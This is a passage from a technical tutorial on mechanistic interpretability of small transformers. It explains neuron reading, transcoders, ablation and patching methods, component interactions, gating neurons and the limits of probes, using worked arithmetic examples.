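The normalization before the MLP is less of a problem for reading ReLU neurons. It multiplies the inputs of all neurons at a position by the same positive number. If the neurons have no biases, including any folded in from LayerNorm, this changes how strongly they activate but not which ones are active.

### Neurons with several meanings

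Effective weights are easy to read when each neuron responds to one feature. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is that a layer has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to judge which text excerpts would activate the neuron. Its judgments were right 87% of the time for the sparse transformer and 61% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained a dense MLP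 to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons.

In a small algorithmic model, a neuron's row lists its response to every token in the vocabulary, so the analyst can see everything that drives it. The row may still be hard to explain if the neuron has one function for some inputs and another for the rest. Plotting the neuron's activation for every pair of operands, as well as its row, often helps to separate the two functions.

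### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a wider MLP that a researcher trains to imitate the original one while keeping few of its neurons active at a time. These neurons, which researchers call features, are supposed to have clearer meanings. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_k f_k(x)

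where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, f_k(x) is the activation of feature k, which is never negative, and λ sets how strongly training favours inactive features.

A transcoder has input and output weights like any MLP, so the maps in the previous tables also apply to it, with features in place of neurons. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position, along the direct route, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its output weights with the later feature's input weights. Only the activation depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues could sometimes tell what a feature did from the weights alone. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest effective weights included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it detects Polish and similar surnames. Their formula for routes through an attention head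 also takes the attention weight as given, so a transcoder doesn't help to explain the attention pattern.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a later preliminary note, reports that a transcoder can match an MLP's output closely and still compute it differently. Its example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. The transcoder learned this correctly from random inputs. But when one input, with a 1 in each of its first three places, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder added a feature that detected this input and produced the whole output for it, which no part of the original layer does. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

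This matters for small algorithmic tasks, where the same inputs recur often. The example task at the start of this section has 16 possible inputs, so each would make up more than 6% of a transcoder's training data. Olah removed the memorizing feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output number changes with each input number. Some other features remained slightly off.

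The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues built allows a more direct test, because its true units are known. They gave a transcoder as many features as the MLP had neurons, with the same number active at a time, but it still didn't recover the neurons exactly. On average, the closest feature to each neuron had output weights with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the neuron's own, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output from the output itself rather than from the MLP's input.

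Many of the features that transcoders reliably find are copies of neurons in the original MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for language models, looking for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, such features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In one layer studied in detail, these features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Most features that reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start were also copies of neurons.

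In their comparison, keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, but transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were also far better at picking out specific two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while for neurons the figure was close to zero.

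Earlier work traced addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in three transcoders, and removing the copies' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had a strong effect, so the neurons seem to be enough for arithmetic.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, can also misrepresent how a multi-layer model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small model that computes a logical function in several known steps. The transcoder can replace these steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results. This is a serious error when separating sublayer contributions, because it assigns a later MLP's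 work to an earlier one.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a cross-layer transcoder with known neurons in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had plotted how much each neuron raises or lowers each possible end year for each possible start year, and some neurons clearly promoted years after the start. The most influential transcoder feature for one correct answer promoted large end years almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. The Goodfire researchers had selected their features using only the 1711 sentence, which may explain part of the difference. This is a good reason to plot a neuron's or feature's effects across all inputs before naming it.

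Reading features off a single input is also risky because a small change in wording can change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active transcoder features before and after. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap averaged 0.57 across layers, where 1 means the same 20 features, and it fell to 0.31 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of this instability comes from the underlying model, at least in GPT-2, which changed its own prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also bounded how far an MLP's output can differ from its transcoder's on inputs near a given sentence, and found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2.

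That last check is much easier in a small algorithmic model, because the analyst can compare the MLP and the transcoder on every possible input and compare their Jacobians too. If the MLP has a few hundred neurons or fewer, though, it makes sense to read the neurons first and train a transcoder only if their rows and activation plots are hard to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons.

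## Removing and swapping a sublayer's output

Ablation replaces a sublayer's output while the model runs, whereas direct attribution and effective weights describe the unmodified model. The choice of replacement can change the result as much as the choice of sublayer.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation replaces a sublayer's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the sublayer's average output over many inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the sublayer's output on another, randomly chosen input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Zero ablation therefore tests what happens when the sublayer adds nothing to the residual stream, mean ablation when it stops responding to the input, and resampling ablation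 when it responds to the wrong input.

The example model from the previous section shows how much the results of these ablations can differ. It reads two digits from 0 to 3 and outputs 1 if their sum s is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. The logit for 1 minus the logit for 0 is the sum of three parts: 0.2 from the embedding, 2.25 × ReLU(s − 3) from the MLP, and a part from attention. To cover all 16 inputs, we can suppose attention's part is 0.4s − 1.7, which matches the earlier value of 0.3 for the digits 3 and 2. The intact model is then always right. The table gives its accuracy in percent after each ablation, with resampling averaged over all 16 possible donors.

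| Replacement | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 37.5 | 100 |
| Mean | 62.5 | 43.8 |
| Resampled | 53.1 | 76.6 |

Setting the MLP's output to zero leaves 0.4s − 1.5, which still has the right sign for every sum, so accuracy stays at 100%. Mean ablation instead adds a constant 1.41, which makes the answer 1 for every sum above 0. The intact MLP outputs 0 for 10 of the 16 inputs and 2.25, 4.5 or 6.75 for the others, but never 1.41.

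For attention, zero is the replacement that creates a combination no input produces. The MLP receives from attention what it would for two 0s, while the unembedding receives what it would for a sum of about 4. The model then answers 1 every time. Replacing attention's output with its mean makes the model answer 0 every time, which scores 25 points higher only because 0 is the right answer more often. In both cases, the digits no longer affect the answer.

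*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that both zeros and means take the model too far from activations it can actually produce. Resampling uses only real outputs, although their combination with the rest of the stream may still be new. Its weakness is that the donor input often has the same right answer as the original. In the example, resampling attention makes the model give the donor's answer, so the 53.1% is how often two random inputs have the same right answer.

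The choice of replacement also matters in large models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour, and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled outputs. Zeros made the circuit look better because they also removed components that suppress the predicted token. Analysts should therefore try more than one replacement and compare each score with the score from always giving the same answer.

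### Patching between two chosen inputs

In patching, the analyst chooses a donor input to differ from the original input in one known respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted input into a run on the clean one, to find what the model needs to keep its answer. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, to find what is enough to restore the answer.

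The clean input 3 2 = has a logit difference of 5.0, and the corrupted input 1 2 = has one of −0.3. Noising attention gives −0.3 and flips the answer to 0, but noising the MLP gives 0.5 and leaves the answer at 1. By this test, only attention is necessary. Denoising gives 5.0 for attention and 4.2 for the MLP, so either one is enough to restore the answer. Patching the MLP's output moves the logit difference by 4.5 in both tests, but it changes the answer only in the denoising test.

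A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Swapping activations between `3 2 =` and `2 3 =` would change nothing in this model, because the model depends only on the sum.

In the add-7 model from earlier, Smithline and Mascioli found a similar gap between the size of a sublayer's contribution and its influence on predictions. At the tens digit, where the MLP supplies about 60% of the correct logit, swapping in another input's MLP output changed only about 10% of the predictions, while swapping attention's output changed about 50%. They conclude that attention carries the information that distinguishes one answer from another.

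### Separating the direct contribution from the total effect

Two extra runs separate attention's direct contribution from its effect through the MLP. In the first, the analyst replaces attention's output but freezes the MLP's output at its value from the original run. In the second, a simple case of path patching, the analyst replaces attention's output only in the input the MLP receives and leaves the original in the residual stream. For the input "3 2 =" and a replacement of zero, the results are as follows.

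| Run | Attention as the unembedding reads it | Attention as the MLP reads it | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | original | original | 5.0 | – |
| MLP frozen | zero | original | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Path to MLP patched | original | zero | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Attention ablated | zero | zero | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The direct effect of 0.3 and the effect of 4.5 through the MLP add up exactly to the total effect of 4.8, as in any one-layer model without normalization. In a deeper model, the analyst has to freeze every later sublayer to isolate the direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) takes a shortcut to the same result by swapping the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalization. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect, which may combine many routes. The effects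 of patching these routes one by one need not add up to the indirect effect.

*First Attentions Last* (2025) cut the path from attention to the MLP in every layer of a multi-layer model and compared the result with removing attention entirely. It concludes that an MLP may not always need the attention output from its own layer, since the residual stream already contains the outputs of earlier attention layers. A one-layer model has no earlier attention, so the same cut leaves its MLP with no information from other positions.

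### Fixing the attention pattern or the values

Replacing attention's whole output changes both which positions each head attends to and what it copies from them. To test these separately, the analyst runs the model on two inputs and records each head's attention weights A_ij and values W_O W_V h_j. The analyst then builds two mixed outputs, one combining the first input's attention weights with the second input's values, and the other combining the second input's weights with the first input's values.

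For reversing a list, the attention weights should depend only on position, so taking them from another input should change nothing, while taking the values from another input should produce that input's answer. In the retrieval task, by contrast, if two sequences contain the same key-value pairs but end with different queried keys, the attention weights of the head that retrieves the value should determine the answer, and swapping its values should have little effect.

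Some heads need both tests. Suppose a head reads two digits, puts 90% of its attention weight on the larger one, and copies the digits as plain numbers. The first input is 3 1 and the second is 1 3.

| Attention weights from | Values from | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 1 | 3 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| 1 3 | 3 1 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |
| 3 1 | 1 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| 1 3 | 1 3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 |

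Swapping the head's whole output has no effect here, but swapping only its attention weights or only its values changes the output by −1.6, because the head finds the maximum only when both come from the same input. An analyst who tried only the full swap might wrongly conclude that the head ignores the digits.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies both tests to a model that processes images and text. Its key patch recomputes a head's attention scores with keys from another image and leaves the values unchanged, while its value patch keeps the attention weights and replaces the values. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces keys and values together in a transformer trained on digit arithmetic, only at one digit's token and only for attention from the output position. This shows what information passes from that token to the output position, but not whether the effect comes through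 the attention pattern or the values.

Two cruder tests alter the attention pattern without a second input. *Represented Is Not Computed* also blocks the route by setting its attention score to −10⁹ before softmax. This shifts the blocked position's weight to the other positions, so what the head copies from them changes too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes each position i, counting from zero, attend to every visible position with the same weight, 1/(i + 1). In the four-digit reversal example, this would cut the weight on the right digit at position 7 from 99.97% to 12.5%. The drop in accuracy would show that the model needs a selective pattern, but not that the pattern has to depend on the digits.

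In a model with more than one layer, changing an early sublayer's output can alter the attention patterns of later heads. Freezing those patterns, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes, separates the effects that pass through them from the effects that pass through values.

### When the losses add up to more than there is to lose

Suppose a model with four possible answers is right 100% of the time with both sublayers, and 25% of the time, which is chance, when either or both are missing. Removing either sublayer alone lowers accuracy by 75 percentage points. The two drops add up to 150 points, although the full model is only 75 points above chance.

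| | Without MLP | With MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 25 | 25 |
| With attention | 25 | 100 |

Neither sublayer improves the result alone. The interaction, which is the part of the joint result that the separate results do not explain, is 100 − 25 − 25 + 25 = 75, the entire gain.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, shares out a joint gain by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to attention heads by switching them on and off. With two sublayers there are only two orders. Writing V for accuracy, A for attention and M for the MLP, attention's share is

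½ [V(A) − V(neither)] + ½ [V(A and M) − V(M)] = ½ (25 − 25) + ½ (100 − 25) = 37.5

The MLP's share is also 37.5, and the two shares now add up to 75. The split is equal because the table is symmetric, so it doesn't show what either sublayer does. In the first hand-built solution to the reverse-and-add-one task, attention copies a digit and the MLP adds one. A model in which attention adds two while copying and the MLP subtracts one would produce the same table and the same split.

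The opposite kind of dependence gives the same split. If either sublayer alone were enough for 100%, removing just one would have no effect, yet each would again get ½ × 75 + ½ × 0 = 37.5. The interaction differs between the two cases, and here it would be 100 − 100 − 100 + 25 = −75. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to AND and OR gates. Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

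Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that when components interact, importance is not an inherent property of any one of them. Shapley values can still help decide which parts of a large model to examine first. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated them for attention and MLP layers separately, and in Llama 3 8B the first attention layer and the first two MLPs had the highest values.

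The later MLPs in GPT-2 Small show OR-like redundancy on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave a book to" with the other person's name. Removing the first MLP made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. Removing any one of the later MLPs had little effect, but removing all of them together was about as harmful as removing the first.

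Part of an interaction can come from how the output is scored. In the patching example, the MLP shifted the logit difference by 4.5 in both directions, so it had no interaction with the rest of the model when measured in logits. The interaction appeared only when scoring by whether the answer flipped, because a flip requires the logit difference to cross zero. It therefore helps to fill in the table twice, once with accuracy and once with logit differences.

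Patching one component at a time generally can't measure its interaction with a later component that reads from it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why. Patching the earlier component lets the later one recompute, and patching the later one leaves the earlier one unchanged. Measuring the interaction requires two more runs that change the earlier component, one with the later component held at its original output and one with it set to a chosen replacement. Comparing these with the same two settings when the earlier component is unchanged shows whether the later component's effect changes when the earlier one does.

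When Kadu and colleagues did this for pairs of heads in the name-completion circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. They call this exploratory, but it shows that interactions between connected components can be small. With two sublayers, all four runs take little enough compute to do every time.

### The trained reverse-and-add-one model without one sublayer

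In *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, the trained model's accuracy on held-out sequences falls from 100% to 17.67% without its MLP and to 29.19% without attention. Always answering 0 would get 42.4% of the output digits in these sequences right, more than either ablated model does. As noted earlier, the held-out sequences are not a random sample.

Always answering 2 would score exactly 17.67%, so the model without its MLP may be answering 2 every time. The tutorial's code ablates the MLP by setting the weight matrix W_out to zero, which leaves in place any constant that the MLP adds to its output. In the tutorial's printout for one sequence, the stream before the MLP already favours the right digit at two of the four positions shown. If the ablated model does answer 2 everywhere, a leftover constant is a likely reason.

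The 29.19% accuracy without attention doesn't show much remaining skill either. The model can predict the first of the eight output digits from the token at the current position, and that digit alone could account for 12.5 percentage points.

These two removals support the claim that the model uses both sublayers. They don't show that attention reverses and the MLP adds one, because many other ways of dividing the task between them would also fail if either were removed. The tutorial has no run with both removed and none with mean or resampled outputs, so the interaction table can't be completed from its results. Swapping attention patterns and values between two sequences would test the proposed roles more directly. The fifth output digit would be the first case to test, because its printed pattern doesn't point to the mirrored digit.

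### Removing attention or MLPs from a given depth onward

In a model with many layers, the analyst can also test at what depth each kind of sublayer stops mattering. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, did this for Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. For each layer k, they zeroed every attention output from layer k to the last layer, then did the same for the MLPs. In each layer of this model, attention and the MLP read the same vector and add their outputs in parallel, so a layer's attention affects MLPs only from the next layer on.

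They reported results for two prompts. For "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", the table gives the rank of the intact model's top next-token choice after each intervention, where 1 means it stayed on top. It also gives the change in the prediction's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

| First layer removed (k) | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
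|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Removing every MLP drops the model's original choice of token to about the rank it would have in a random ordering of the roughly 50,000-token vocabulary. Keeping only the first layer's MLP brings it back to rank 29. Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final choice of token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. They think attention mainly brings in context before the MLPs refine and stabilise the result.

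The ranks support this only for removals that start early. From layer 10 to layer 16, the original choice ranks lower without attention than without the MLPs. The entropy still changes far more without the MLPs, so which sublayer matters more in the middle layers depends on the measure.

In a second experiment on the other prompt, they removed attention at every position except the last and examined the model's predictions after two words inside the prompt. After "recognition", the change in entropy fell from 7.77 when the removal began at layer 1 to 0.20 when it began at layer 23. After "symbolic", the change was still 2.39 when the removal began at layer 10 and fell to 0.11 when it began at layer 23. So the two positions stop depending on later attention at different depths. Some decline is expected anyway, because starting later removes fewer sublayers.

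All these interventions set sublayer outputs to zero, and removing up to 24 sublayers at once can produce vectors that never occur in normal use. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not compared zeros with mean ablation or with a frozen attention pattern. Zeroing also removes the constant part of each sublayer's output, so the collapse to rank 29,138 may partly reflect the loss of constants that later layers rely on.

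### Why later components seem to compensate

In the Hydra study described earlier, later layers partly compensated for an ablated layer. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the logit boost that the removed component had provided.

In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads help write the right name to the output in the name-completion task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads, known as backups, made up for much of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

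Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring how much removing a head changed the output, first with the main heads present and then with them gone. Heads whose effect grew were suspected backups. To test this, they removed the main heads and froze the suspected backups at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, so the change in the backups' outputs had kept it up.

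Compensation may depend on the kind of ablation. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, inserted outputs from a prompt without a repeated name. In their tests, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Removal alone would have ranked one name mover far too low, because removing it from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while restoring it in the corrupted run raised the difference by 2.58.

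*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation often involves no new activity. Suppose an early component adds 2.0 to a logit difference, and a later neuron reads that contribution and adds −1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's −1.4, so the logit difference falls by 0.6 rather than 2.0. The neuron has only stopped cancelling part of the early component's contribution, though it appears to have repaired 1.4 of the damage. The paper calls such a component a counterweight.

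To test this, they changed the early component gradually. They gave language models true and false statements to judge and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of the verdict. They set those neurons to values between their activations on the true and false versions of a statement. A backup that switches on after a failure should do little until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal.

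Across four models, 68 of 81 later neurons and similar units responded linearly. Of those, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that could respond also did so linearly, and all seven counteracted the signal. The evidence for the larger models comes from one true-or-false task and from units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other tasks or units. The three heads that didn't respond linearly could still be backups that switch on.

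The same scale shows another problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. An activation of 4 favours neither, so setting it to 4 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 moves it past 3, to a point four times as far from 4 as 3 is. Zero ablation therefore reverses and exaggerates the signal, which also makes any counterweight respond more strongly.

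In a one-layer model, only the MLP can compensate, and only for ablated attention. It is compensating if ablating attention raises the loss more when the MLP's output is frozen at its original value than when the MLP recomputes it. In the two-digit example, the loss was 0.3 with the MLP frozen and 4.8 with it free to recompute, so that MLP passes on attention's signal rather than compensating for the ablation.

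## How an MLP separates tokens by function

Ablation shows whether a model needs its MLP, but not how the MLP treats tokens. In arithmetic, a model often has to treat the same token differently depending on its position. A 3 raises the answer in 3 − 2 but lowers it in 5 − 3, and a minus sign can be the operator in the question or the sign of the answer.

### Identity and function

A model separates tokens by identity when it responds differently to different tokens, such as 3 and 7. A counting model with one neuron per symbol does this. Separating tokens by identity is easy because the embedding already gives each token its own vector. A model separates tokens by function when its response depends on the token's role. It may then respond differently to the same token in two roles, or treat different tokens alike because they have the same role.

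Comparing a neuron's activations on the same token in two different roles helps show whether the neuron responds to the token's function. Suppose a neuron is active for +, − and = but not for digits. It may be detecting operators in general, or it may have a large weight for each of these three tokens. Comparing operators with digits can't distinguish these explanations, because no token belongs to both classes.

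The minus sign has two functions in the models that Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. In 325−329=−004, the first minus sign is the operator and the second is the sign of the answer. Every answer starts with a sign, including positive ones such as 325−129=+196. They treat reading the operator in the question and reading the sign of the answer as separate subtasks. A model that handles both addition and subtraction has to do both subtasks, because it must choose between adding the digits, subtracting the second number from the first, and subtracting the first from the second.

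An MLP reads only the vector at its own position, so that vector must already contain information about the token's role. The position embedding can provide this if each role always occurs at the same position. GPT-2's first MLP, for example, marks the first position regardless of which token is there. Otherwise, attention must bring in information about the surrounding tokens, which the MLP can then combine with the token's identity.

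### A gate made of two neurons

Suppose a position holds a digit v from 0 to 9. Attention has read the operator before it and written a flag f, which is 0 for plus and 1 for minus. The model needs v after a plus and −v after a minus. Two neurons are enough:

n₁ = ReLU(v − 10f)

n₂ = ReLU(v + 10f − 10)

The output is n₁ − n₂.

| Input | v | f | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + 3 | 3 | 0 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(−7) = 0 | 3 |
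| − 3 | 3 | 1 | ReLU(−7) = 0 | ReLU(3) = 3 | −3 |
| + 7 | 7 | 0 | ReLU(7) = 7 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | 7 |
| − 7 | 7 | 1 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(7) = 7 | −7 |

The flag shifts each neuron's input by 10, more than any digit can offset, so only one neuron can be active at a time.

No linear map of v and f can do this. Even with a constant term, such a map has the form αv + βf + γ, so changing plus to minus changes its output by β for every digit. The correct change is −2v, which is −6 for a 3 and −14 for a 7. Giving each digit its own vector doesn't help, because the output is still the sum of a digit term and a flag term.

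The flag also has to be accurate. If softmax leaves some attention weight elsewhere and f is 0.9 instead of 1, the input − 7 produces −6. At f = 0.5, both neurons output 2 and the result is 0.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a more general gate for choosing between two values x and y, both between 0 and 1. With a flag p, the sum ReLU(x + p − 1) + ReLU(y − p) equals x when p is 1 and y when p is 0. Similar neurons can detect a token's role. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) uses the fact that ReLU(a + b − 1), for a and b that are each 0 or 1, is 1 only when both are 1. If a is 1 only for minus tokens and b is 1 only after an equals sign has occurred, ReLU(a + b − 1) detects a minus used as the sign of the answer, and ReLU(a − b) detects one used as an operator.

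Attention can also do the gating, through which tokens each head reads. Suppose one head copies the second operand's value, v, to the answer position, and another copies −v. If the first head gives a minus sign a much higher score than any digit and copies nothing from it, that head contributes v in an addition problem and nothing in a subtraction problem such as 5 − 3 =. If the second head does the same with plus signs, the two outputs add up to v for addition and −v for subtraction, without an MLP.

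*2 digit subtraction* describes a trained model that predicts the sign of the answer and then the number. When it predicts the number, one head attends to the larger operand and another to the smaller one. The MLP can therefore reuse the same calculation when the operands change places.

### Reserving dimensions for control tokens

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-built model that keeps digits and control tokens apart from the start. The first entry of each token's vector holds the digit's value, and is zero for control tokens. Other entries mark the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign, and one more is 1 only for the equals sign. A head that sums digit values can read the first entry, where control tokens add zero to the sum.

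The control tokens determine each digit's weight and sign. Attention scores that fall with distance give each digit a tenth of the weight of the one before it, and every control token restarts the scale. Operand digits add to the total, but digits after the equals sign subtract from it, because at each step the model has to write out what is left of the sum. To choose the next digit, the model computes the error e for each candidate, and a pair of neurons computes its absolute value as ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e). The candidate with the smallest absolute error gets the highest logit.

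The model's designer doubts that a transformer could learn this solution, partly because its very large logits would make training unstable. Training also does not particularly favor giving each class its own coordinate. A trained model is more likely to represent a class as a direction that mixes many coordinates, so the analyst has to search for that direction.

### Finding the separation in a trained model

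The first step, before looking at any activations, is to sort the tokens into classes by their role in the task. For subtraction, the classes might be first operand, second operand, operator, separator, answer sign and answer digit. A token can belong to more than one class.

The analyst then averages the vectors for each combination of token and role, and compares the classes in the embedding, after attention and in the MLP's output. In the gating example, the embedding of a 7 is the same after a plus as after a minus. After attention, the two vectors differ by the flag, and the difference is the same for a 3 as for a 7. In the MLP's output, the difference is −6 for a 3 and −14 for a 7. The analyst can therefore measure how much the effect of a role varies between tokens. This variation is zero if the role only adds a label to the vector, so a nonzero value means that the role changes how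 the model treats the token.

The next step is to group neurons by the classes that activate them. Over the ten digits, n₁ averages 4.5 after a plus and 0 after a minus, while n₂ averages 0 after a plus and 4.5 after a minus. Averages can hide that a neuron responds to only one token in a class, so it helps to list the activations for each token too.

Some neurons in language models respond to a token's function more than its identity. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mentioned earlier by measuring how much of each neuron's output falls in the part of the residual stream that carries the result. Using the same criterion, it found 16 neurons for calculations with months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28, so the model uses largely the same neurons for numbers and for names of months. When the researchers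 set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, addition accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%.

Other arithmetic neurons respond to properties of the operands or the result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found neurons that respond to numbers in a certain range or with a certain remainder. Some neurons respond when the two operands are equal, which can't be determined from either operand alone.

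Grouping neurons can also miss distinctions that the model makes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that was active for "it's", for a slash after "and", and for "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the unembedding also acts on the rest of the residual stream. In a second model, one neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy", a difference that sorting neurons into active and inactive would have missed. Both models were trained with extra pressure to keep most neurons inactive, which may make such cases more common.

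Another approach is to look for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions that may cut across many neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) did this for grammar and meaning in language models. One test was to find a sentence with the same grammatical structure as a given sentence but different words, among 70 that shared the original's meaning. The grammar subspace captured structure well even though sentences with matching structure had few tokens in common, so token identity probably doesn't explain the result.

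Finally, the analyst swaps the class component and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the gating example, giving + 7 the flag of − 7 while leaving the digit alone should change the output from 7 to −7. In a trained model, the first candidate to try for the class component is the difference between the same token's average vectors in its two roles.

That difference may not be enough. In a model that both adds and subtracts, Quirke and colleagues replaced the whole set of activations that selects the operation, just before the last layer combines them. The answer to a subtraction problem then changed to the correct addition digit 96% of the time. No single "operator direction" produced this change. An analyst who tried only one direction might have concluded that the model doesn't store the choice of operation there. The result comes from one model and one random seed.

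### Why a successful probe proves little

A common way to look for classes is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Suppose an arithmetic model has 14 tokens, each with a vector of 128 numbers. Unless the vectors happen to be linearly dependent, a linear probe can fit any labels, because it has 128 weights to adjust and only 14 values to match. It can separate operators from digits, but it can also fit any of the other 16,383 ways to give each token one of two labels. With a constant term, a linear probe can fit every two-class labelling of up to 129 points in general position, and half of all such labellings of 258 points.

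A probe tested on new sequences can succeed by recognizing tokens it has already seen. Adding more sequences doesn't solve this in the embedding, where 10,000 examples of 14 tokens are still only 14 different vectors (apart from position). After attention, the vectors vary more, but those for the same token may still be close together. To test for function, the analyst should hold out whole tokens, for example by training the probe on the digits 0 to 6 in both operand positions and testing it on 7, 8 and 9. If a class has only one or two tokens, the analyst can hold out contexts instead.

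Large datasets have a similar problem. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested 28 layers of a language model on six datasets, and a linear classifier fitted the real training labels perfectly for 152 of the 168 layer-dataset pairs. Perfect training accuracy is therefore too common to be much evidence about a particular layer.

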